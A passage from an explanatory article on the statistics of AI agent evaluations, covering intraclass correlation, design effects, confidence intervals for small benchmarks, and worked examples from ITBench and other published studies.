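| 2 | 200 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

As a guide to similar scenarios, 10,000 runs of these 100 are slightly less precise than single runs of 300 different ones.

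Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Miller considers a true-or-false test in which the model always gives its likelier answer, so every p becomes 0 or 1. The within-scenario variance disappears, but the between-scenario variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The error from a single run of each question stays the same, and repetition can no longer reduce it.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

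The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It is 0 if p is the same in every scenario and 1 if each scenario always gives the same result. In Miller's example it is 1/3.

Evaluators sometimes pool all N × n runs and treat them as independent, which gives a variance of (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(N × n). Dividing the correct variance for generalized accuracy by this pooled one gives the *design effect*:

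(n × σ_b² + σ_w²) / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Pooling understates the variance by this factor. With ten runs per scenario and an ICC of 1/3, the factor is 4, so the true standard error is twice the pooled one, and 1,000 runs contain as much information as 250 independent runs.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median ICC was 0.74. Pooling a model's 495 runs typically gave an interval half as wide as it should have been for new problems. For the same 99 problems, the interval was typically twice as wide as it should have been, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. For GPT-4.1, which solved 59.6% of the problems, the 95% interval was 8.6 percentage points wide when pooled, 18.2 for new problems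 and 4.1 for the fixed set. Using the intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

Running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would have narrowed the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. Repetition had little random variation to average out because about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. These models wrote one program per run, without tools and mostly at a low temperature of 0.3, so agents may well have lower ICCs.

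### ICC in agent evaluations

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ICC on two benchmarks, running nearly all of the agents 64 times on each question. They used all 165 questions in GAIA's public validation set, which range from Level 1 (one tool at most) to Level 3 (any number of tools and steps). They also used 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose answers require combining several documents. The table shows two agents with web search, built on models that newer ones have since replaced.

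| Questions | GPT-4o success rate | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 success rate | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA Level 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES (50) | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

Six other set-ups had ICCs between 0.617 and 0.713 on FRAMES.

Mustahsan and colleagues also recalculated the GAIA values from fewer runs to see when they settled. They conclude that Levels 1 and 2 need 8 to 16 runs per question and Level 3 about 32. On Level 1, for example, the estimate for GPT-4o fell steadily from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64 runs.

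Most of that fall comes from the formula they used. It uses the variance of the observed question averages as σ_b², but chance differences between runs add σ_w²/n to that variance, so the ICC comes out too high when there are few runs. The table compares the published values for GPT-4o on Level 1 with the average values this formula would give if the true ICC were 0.558.

| Runs per question | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
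|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published ICC | 0.648 | 0.614 | 0.587 | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.561 |
| Expected from the formula | 0.638 | 0.602 | 0.581 | 0.570 | 0.564 | 0.561 |

Subtracting σ_w²/n from the variance of the question averages removes the error. Zhou and colleagues made this correction and tested how well a small pilot predicts the ICC on other questions. The prediction was off by about 0.1 on average with two or three runs of each question, compared with 0.08 with all five runs. So two or three runs are probably enough for a rough ICC, and beyond that the main limit is the number of questions.

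### Dividing 400 runs

Mustahsan and colleagues work out how best to spend 400 runs when σ_b² is five times σ_w². The σ_w² term is the same for every split, because N × n is always 400, so only σ_b²/N changes. Measured in units of σ_w², the variance is

- 5/100 + 1/400 = 0.0525 for 100 scenarios run 4 times each
- 5/10 + 1/400 = 0.5025 for 10 scenarios run 40 times each

The square root of 0.0525/0.5025 is 0.32, so the standard error is 68% lower with 100 scenarios. For an agent with a 50% success rate, the standard errors in percentage points are:

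| Scenarios × runs | Error for similar scenarios | Error for these scenarios | Error if all runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 40 | 14.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 40 × 10 | 7.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 × 4 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 400 × 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

An evaluator who has 400 scenarios and wants to estimate generalized accuracy should therefore run each of them once. Mustahsan and colleagues call a ratio of five between between-scenario and within-scenario variance typical, but that implies an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. This hardly affects their conclusion, because even with their lowest ICC, 0.304, the standard error would be 61% lower with 100 scenarios than with 10.

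The last column of the table uses another formula from the same paper for the standard error, √(μ(1 − μ)/(N × n)), where μ is the average success rate. The formula treats all runs as independent, so it gives 2.5 points for every split, which contradicts the budget example. For 10 scenarios run 40 times, that figure is too small by a factor of nearly six.

Mustahsan and colleagues' published intervals don't follow this formula either. For GPT-4o on GAIA Level 1, the interval is 14.0% to 31.4%, or 8.7 points either side of the average. Treating the 3,392 runs as independent would give 1.4 points. The published interval fits a calculation from the spread of the 53 question averages, which is the right method for generalized accuracy, so readers can rely on the intervals but not on the formula.

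### Does a high ICC mean good reliability?

Mustahsan and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good reliability and one below 0.5 poor. They also advise developers who replace one part of a larger system to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too. The thresholds come from a guideline for research that measures people, where a good test separates one patient from another. For agents, the equivalent is a test that separates easy questions from hard ones, but people rarely evaluate agents for that purpose.

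Most companies would prefer an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every scenario to one that always passes half the scenarios and always fails the rest. Yet the first agent has an ICC of 0, which counts as poor, and the second has a perfect ICC of 1.

The same problem affects the paper's main example. On GAIA Level 3, the ICC rose from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was dramatically more consistent. For a question with success rate p, the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p), which averages 2σ_w² across questions. Based on their figures, this average is about 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 was less consistent. GPT-4o was more consistent because it failed almost every time. The ICC rose because GPT-5 could solve some questions and not others, which increased σ_b² from 0.019 to 0.160.

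The within-scenario variance is a better measure of consistency, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing it as well. It should be reported with the success rate, because an agent that always fails has a within-scenario variance of zero.

A high ICC is desirable when it compares agents instead of scenarios, because the higher it is, the better a single run separates them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates this ICC as the share of the variance in scores that lies between different agent set-ups doing the same task. Pooled over three tasks, the share was 39.4%. By the standard formula, each set-up would need seven runs for the reliability of their averages to reach 80%, a common threshold.

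More scenarios can't settle every comparison either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) scored the reliability of rankings from 22 agent benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete agents scored at least 0.935. Rankings of the underlying models, which should hold whatever agent framework (the software around the model) is used, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the models' scores by less than 0.1, because the effect of the framework would still be uncertain. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three frameworks. Evaluators in that position need to test models in more frameworks to rank them.

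### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios

Repetition helps more when the evaluator wants the difference between two agents and runs both on the same scenarios. If a scenario is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out of the difference. Write σ_d² for the variance, from scenario to scenario, of the gap between the two agents' success probabilities. Then

variance of the difference in scores = σ_d²/N + (σ_w² of agent A + σ_w² of agent B)/(N × n)

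Similar agents find the same scenarios hard, so σ_d² is often small, while the variance from luck adds up across both agents. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that luck usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. One comparison was between two training methods that started from the same model, tested on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from luck was about six times that from the choice of problems. Averaging the results of five successive saved versions of each model raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

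Temperature also affects which source of variation is larger. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, the choice of questions contributed more to the variation in scores at a temperature of 0.2, and chance differences between runs contributed more at 0.8.

Miller gives an example with 198 questions and two models whose success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. Running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference that the evaluation would detect 80% of the time from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 because an arithmetic slip makes σ_d² 1/9 instead of 1/12.) For a fixed total number of runs, though, adding scenarios is better than repeating them.

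### How many rounds does a small difference need?

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose 60,000 coding runs were described earlier, calculated how many times an evaluator must run the 500 problems to detect an improvement. They allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and required an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Standard deviation between rounds | Rounds per agent for a 2-point difference | Rounds per agent for a 1-point difference |
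|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest observed) | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 9 | 36 |
| 1.8 points (highest observed) | 13 | 51 |

To see where the 9 comes from, write σ for the standard deviation between rounds and r for the number of rounds. Each agent's average has a standard error of σ/√r, so the difference between two agents has a standard error of σ × √(2/r). An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 × σ × √(2/r) and solving for r gives

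r = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, this is 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, which rounds up to 9 rounds. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples this to 35.3, or 36 rounds. Testing two agents would take 9,000 runs for a 2-point difference and 36,000 for a 1-point difference.

These numbers hold only for the same 500 problems. The standard deviation σ describes how much an agent's score varies when it repeats those problems, so it equals √(σ_w²/500) and excludes variation from the choice of problems. Nine rounds can show that one agent is better on this benchmark, but not that it is better at fixing software in general. Suppose the gap between the two agents varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20 points. The choice of 500 problems then adds a standard error of 0.9 points, so even with unlimited rounds, the evaluator would detect a true 2-point advantage across all such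 problems only about 61% of the time.

The table doesn't apply to smaller benchmarks either. With 50 problems and the same within-scenario variance, σ would be 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference on those 50 problems would take 89 rounds. That is about as many runs as nine rounds of 500 problems.

### When repetition is worth its cost

Sometimes an evaluator has no more scenarios, or could only add near copies. Five refund requests that differ only in the colour of the kettle being returned are almost one scenario run five times. Miller gives an example using MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages. The standard error was 1.88 times as large when the calculation allowed for the similarity between versions of the same problem as when it treated all 2,500 questions as independent.

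Writing new scenarios may also cost far more than running old ones. If a scenario costs S to write and check and each run costs R, the number of runs per scenario that gives the smallest error for a given budget is

n = √((σ_w²/σ_b²) × (S/R))

If a scenario costs $200, a run costs $2 and σ_w² is twice σ_b², as in Miller's example, the best n is about 14. A budget of $10,000 would pay for 49 scenarios run once each, with a standard error of 7.1 points, or 43 scenarios run 14 times each, with a standard error of 4.7 points. With the much higher ICCs that Zhou and colleagues measured, repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. They also found that the exact number of runs matters little. Five runs per problem would give an interval only 9% wider than the best design if the ideal number were 1.6, and 1.3% wider if it were 16.

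An evaluator who wants to estimate pass^k has to repeat scenarios regardless of expense, because running even a thousand scenarios once each gives no estimate of pass^2.

Rare failures can also justify many runs of a single scenario. If an agent sends one refund in 100 to the wrong card, 100 runs have a 63% chance of revealing the fault, and 299 runs have a 95% chance. If the fault could occur on any refund, 299 different refund requests would be just as likely to reveal it and would test more of the agent's work. Repetition is better when the evaluator suspects that the fault depends on a detail of one scenario, such as a customer having two cards on file.

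## What can be concluded from a few dozen scenarios?

A few dozen scenarios are enough to detect a large difference between two agents, but usually not to tell which of two closely matched agents is better. Even if an agent never solved a certain kind of problem in testing, it could still solve that kind surprisingly often. ITBench, the 2025 benchmark of IT incidents described earlier, is a useful example because its published standard error is probably less than half of what it should be for incidents outside the benchmark.

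Benchmarks of this size are still common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine evaluations in the testing firm's current index of model ability. Three of them have 40, 66 and 70 tasks, and each task is run three to five times. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agents on only 12 infrastructure tasks, and they plan to expand to between 40 and 60. Another evaluation in the Artificial Analysis index has 91 tasks, but they share only four work settings. If tasks in the same setting tend to be easy or hard together, we learn less from them than from 91 unrelated tasks.

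### ITBench's standard error

Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from the first version of the ITBench paper, from February 2025. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones it tested, but the statistical problem is the same for any benchmark with only a few dozen scenarios.

Jha and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-4o ten times on each of 42 incident scenarios. It diagnosed the fault in 13.81% of runs, or 58 out of 420, and the published standard error is 1.67 percentage points. Treating all 420 runs as independent gives almost the same figure:

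√(0.1381 × 0.8619 / 420) = 1.68 points

But ten runs of one scenario tend to have similar results. The previous section's design effect corrects for this, and with ten runs per scenario it is 1 + 9 × ICC. An ICC of 0.5, near the middle of the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for agents, gives a design effect of 5.5 and a standard error of about 4 points. The 95% interval for similar incidents then widens from 10.5%–17.1% to roughly 6%–22%.

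Even that may be too narrow, because the 42 scenarios are 21 incidents, each with and without records of user requests, called traces. If the agent had the same success probability on both versions of every incident, the benchmark would amount to 21 scenarios with 20 runs each, and the standard error would be about 5.5 points. But the two versions weren't that similar. For one incident, the agent's diagnosis rate was about 80% with traces and zero without them. So if the ICC is 0.5, the standard error is between 4 and 5.5 points.

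The ICC of 0.5 is an assumption. The paper doesn't give the numbers needed to calculate it, since its appendix shows the results for individual scenarios only as bar charts. The text gives a few counts and the success rates for easy, medium and hard scenarios. If the remaining successes were spread across scenarios as evenly as those numbers allow, the standard error would be at least 2.5 points. If each scenario gave the same result on every run, it would be about 5.3 points. Both figures treat the 42 scenarios as unrelated.

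The published error overstates the uncertainty in the agent's accuracy on these 42 scenarios alone. The error should be 1.2 points if the ICC is 0.5.

Some of the paper's comparisons are better supported than others. GPT-4o diagnosed 36% of runs on easy scenarios, 7.7% on medium ones and 5% on hard ones. Jha and colleagues used a test that treats runs as independent to compare such rates, and concluded that performance consistently declines with difficulty. The gap between easy and hard is 5.9 standard errors by that test and about 2.5 with an ICC of 0.5, so it's probably real. The gap between medium and hard is only about one standard error even if the runs are independent, so these results don't show that the hard scenarios were harder for GPT-4o to diagnose than the medium ones.

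Readers should also check which version a quoted ITBench score comes from. Jha and colleagues published a conference version in July 2025 with 102 scenarios in total, up from 94. Its abstract gives a success rate of 11.4% on incidents, where the February abstract gave 13.8%. The two abstracts probably report different tasks, because 11.43% was already GPT-4o's score for *repairing* incidents in February.

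### What zero successes can rule out

Each model failed all 100 of its attempts to repair the ten hard scenarios, which were five incidents in two versions each. What these failures rule out depends on the question being asked.

One hundred failures in a row put a 95% upper limit of 3% on the agent's average success rate if it kept trying to repair these ten scenarios. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 3.0%. The limit also holds if p differs between scenarios, because for a given average, 100 failures are most likely when p is the same in all of them.

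An agent that repaired none of ten hard scenarios might still be able to repair about a quarter of similar ones. Suppose it always repairs a share s of such scenarios and never repairs the rest. The chance that ten scenarios picked at random include none of the repairable ones is (1 − s)^10, which falls to 5% when s is 26%. More runs of the same ten scenarios wouldn't lower this upper limit of 26%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 different scenarios without a success.

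The 26% limit is too low in two cases. If the two versions of each incident are either both repairable or both unrepairable, the sample is really five incidents, and the limit rises to 45%. If "could repair" includes scenarios with only a 10% chance of success per run, ten runs will miss many of them, and the limit is about 40% even if the ten scenarios are unrelated.

The upper limit on the average success rate over similar hard scenarios is 3% if the ICC is 0 and 26% if it is 1. With an ICC of 0.5, it is about 10%, assuming the scenarios' success probabilities follow a beta distribution.

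ITBench's cost-management results are an extreme case. GPT-4o scored 33% at finding the cause of a rise in cloud spending, but on only two scenarios, one easy and one hard. With two observations, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the average instead of the usual 1.96. If the two success rates differed by as little as 11 points, the interval would run from 0% to 100%. The 0% for cost management in the February abstract is the score for fixing the problem. The agent failed in both scenarios, but it could still be able to fix up to 78% of similar ones. The July version reports a score of 25.8%.

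### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval and others on 80,000 simulated evaluations with known success rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, counting how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

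Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success and we observe ten results. About 35% of the time, all ten are successes, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Across all possible outcomes, the interval contains the true success rate of 90% only about 65% of the time.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate success rate implies. It includes every candidate rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. The *exact interval* uses the binomial probabilities directly and is usually a little wider than necessary. A simple Bayesian interval treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The table compares all four intervals for ten runs of one scenario. The first two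 rows match GPT-4o's diagnosis results on two ITBench scenarios.

| Successes in ten runs | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 41% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

All of these intervals assume independent results, so they suit ten runs of one scenario or one run each of many unrelated scenarios. They don't correct the ITBench calculation. A Wilson interval for 58 successes in 420 runs is 10.8% to 17.4%, as misleadingly narrow as the original.

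One remedy is to resample whole scenarios, a form of *bootstrapping*. The evaluator draws 42 scenarios at random from the original 42, allowing repeats and keeping each scenario's ten runs together, and averages their scores. The evaluator does this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. For ITBench, it would be better to draw 21 incidents and keep both versions of each together. The same procedure works for pass@k and pass^k.

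Miller reaches a similar result with a formula, the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

Neither method is reliable with very few scenarios. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, both clustered standard errors and ordinary bootstrapping of individual results gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Resampling also can't produce a result that isn't in the data. ITBench's ten hard scenarios produced only failures, so every resample would contain only failures and the interval for the repair rate would run from 0% to 0%.

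### Bayesian and hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* estimates the average success rate and the differences between scenarios together. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, each group of related questions has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. The distribution's average is θ, and a second parameter, d, controls how similar the groups are. For repeated runs, each scenario is a group, and its runs replace the questions. The ICC is then 1/(d + 1), so a d of 1 corresponds to an ICC of 0.5. The evaluator doesn't have to assume a value for d, because the estimate averages over all plausible values, weighted using the data.

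This was the only method in the simulations of grouped questions that gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. It had an advantage, since Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model the method assumes. It generally still did at least as well as the usual interval on data that didn't match its starting assumptions. With a handful of scenarios, though, the starting assumption about d will noticeably affect the answer, so an evaluator should report that assumption.

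In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler Bayesian method that treats each question separately. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of n, its estimated success probability on that question is (c + 1)/(n + 2), and its score is the average of these estimates. They tested how many runs it took to reach a stable ranking of eleven models on mathematics competitions. On one competition, their method needed about 44 runs per question on average and pass@k needed about 70. On another, the figures were 27 and 49. Their method also did better in a simulation with 30 questions and known success probabilities.

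This is good evidence that rankings by pass@k take longer to stabilize, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian score is better than a plain average, because Hariri and colleagues prove that the two always rank models in the same order. The comparison with pass@k is also a little unfair. The target was the ranking by average accuracy over 80 runs, and pass@k may never produce that ranking because it measures something else.

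The method can also inflate a weak agent's scores. It initially assumes that all success probabilities are equally likely for each question, which pulls each estimate towards 50%. It would raise GPT-4o's diagnosis score in ITBench from 13.8% to 19.8%. For the hard scenarios that no model repaired, it would give a repair rate of 8.3% with a standard error of 2.4 points, although 100 failures in 100 runs put the upper limit for those scenarios at 3%. A hierarchical model largely avoids this because it can use the low success rates in other scenarios when estimating each one.

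Hariri and colleagues' intervals also cover only the given questions, so they are too narrow for predicting performance on new ones.

### Is 47% better than 46%?

When two agents attempt the same scenarios, the evaluator should compare them scenario by scenario. Miller recommends this for language models, and the idea is much older in statistics. The evaluator subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each scenario, then calculates the standard error from the spread of those differences. If SE_A and SE_B are the two agents' separate standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores on the same scenarios, this gives

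SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Declaring no winner whenever two intervals overlap, as Hariri and colleagues suggest, is stricter than necessary. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors. A direct test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.8, or less if r is positive.

Per-scenario results can also show how much of a difference comes from a single scenario. In ITBench, GPT-4o made 38 correct diagnoses with traces and 20 without, in 210 runs each. The scenario that it could diagnose only with traces accounts for between 6 and 8 of the 18 extra successes, depending on whether the count in the main text or the rate in the appendix is used. Traces probably help, but at least a third of the measured benefit comes from one of the 21 scenarios.

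The same approach can test a close ranking on ITBench-AA, the 2026 version that uses recorded incidents. At its launch in May, Artificial Analysis and IBM reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Each agent attempted 59 tasks three times. A run scores zero if the agent misses any true cause. Otherwise, the score is the share of the components it named that were true causes, so naming the right component and one wrong one scores 0.5.

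A one-point lead amounts to fewer than two fully correct runs out of 177. Suppose the two agents had identical results except for two runs, on different tasks, that only Opus 4.7 got right. Its lead would be 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8, which isn't statistically significant. The agents surely differed on many more tasks, so the actual standard error must be larger. The launch results therefore don't show which agent was better.

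As an estimate of performance on similar tasks, a score of 47% on 59 tasks has a standard error of at most 6.5 points, and 6 is a reasonable guess. If the correlation r between two such agents' per-task scores is 0.7, the gap between them needs to be about 9 points to be significant. By that standard, the launch results show a significant difference between Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 30%, but not between Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max.

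The top of the ranking has since changed but is just as close. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, Step 5 Preview second with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash third with 52.5%. The gap between first and second equals about one run. The best score has risen by about 9 points since May, roughly the smallest gain that 59 tasks could establish.

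Extra runs do help when the questions are fixed. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) checks whether open-weight models hosted by different companies are less accurate than a reference copy. On a small set of questions about long documents, Artificial Analysis increased the number of runs per question from 10 to 25, and the average 95% interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The extra runs alone would have narrowed it to about ±3.0, but the firm also corrected two answers and updated the grader. Repetition works well here because the aim is to detect differences between two copies of a model, and a handful of questions can reveal them.

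### When 20 to 50 scenarios are enough

Anthropic argues that 20 to 50 tasks are a good start, because early changes to an agent often have large effects, which a small sample can detect. More mature agents may need larger sets.

The table uses Miller's two-model example from the previous section (evenly spread success probabilities with a correlation of 0.5). It gives the smallest true difference, in percentage points, that an evaluator would detect 80% of the time for scenarios of the same kind.

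| Scenarios | 1 run of each | 5 runs of each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 24 | 18 |
| 50 | 26 | 15 | 11 |
| 200 | 13 | 8 | 6 |

Giving a refund agent a tool it lacked might well raise its success rate by 40 points, a gain that would be detectable with 20 scenarios. Rewording its instructions might add 3 points, which would usually go undetected even with 200 scenarios and unlimited runs. Two versions of the same agent may be more alike than this example assumes, which would make smaller differences detectable.

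Anthropic's advice also holds when a team mainly wants to fix the particular failures it has collected. The team then doesn't need to generalise to other scenarios, and it can tell from a few runs of each failed scenario whether the fixes work.

If the team collects requests that the agent failed once, the agent may appear to improve even when it hasn't changed, because some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scenarios that fail on a first run then have an average success probability of one third, so an unchanged agent would pass about a third of them on the next attempt. The team might credit this improvement to its latest change. It can avoid this mistake by running the old and new versions on the collected scenarios and comparing those results, ignoring the original failures.

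Anthropic also recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent already passes nearly 100% of the time, to catch anything that gets worse. A small set will catch a serious breakdown. But an agent that passes 30 such tasks once each could still fail on up to 9.5% of similar ones, so a perfect score doesn't show that the agent is ready to work unsupervised.

### Do the scenarios resemble real work?

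Every confidence interval for "similar scenarios" assumes that the tested scenarios are a random sample of the work in question. Benchmark developers rarely choose scenarios that way. Jha and colleagues examined 105 real incidents from their company's online services and turned some of the patterns into scenarios, but left out incidents that were too difficult to reproduce accurately. If incidents that are hard to reproduce are also hard to repair, the benchmark is easier than the real work, and the confidence interval does not account for this difference.

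The mix of scenarios also affects the score. Half of ITBench's incident scenarios include request traces, but Jha and colleagues say that only about 20% of applications have tracing enabled. GPT-4o repaired incidents in 20% of runs with traces and 2.9% of runs without them. Reweighting the results so that scenarios with traces make up 20% of the total lowers its repair score from 11.4% to 6.3%. That drop is more than three times the published standard error of 1.52 points.

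The mix of scenarios can even decide which model scores higher. ITBench also has 50 scenarios about checking computer systems against security rules, on which GPT-4o mini scored 25.2% and GPT-4o scored 24.7%. The scenarios fall into four classes. GPT-4o led by 40.3% to 16.2% on the easiest class, while GPT-4o mini led by 30.4% to 7.6% on another. If all four classes had equal weight, GPT-4o would lead by 26.2% to 24.8%. A company that needs only one kind of check would learn more from the score for that class, even though it rests on fewer scenarios.

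Generating more scenarios automatically doesn't necessarily make a benchmark more representative. Jha and colleagues point out that in one application, a fault that disables a component could be applied to any of 18 components, and that such variations could produce thousands of scenarios. These would test whether an agent copes with that kind of fault wherever it occurs, but not whether it copes with incident patterns that the developers left out.

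A company with records of its own work can do better by drawing scenarios at random from those records. The kettle shop, for example, could sample last month's requests. If it chose the most memorable complaints instead, the set would be harder and the agent would probably score lower than it would in practice. If the shop already has a hand-picked set, it can sort both the scenarios and the real requests into types, then weight each type's score by its share of the real requests. If a type has no scenarios, it has no score to weight, so the shop would have to write some scenarios before it could estimate how the agent handles those requests.
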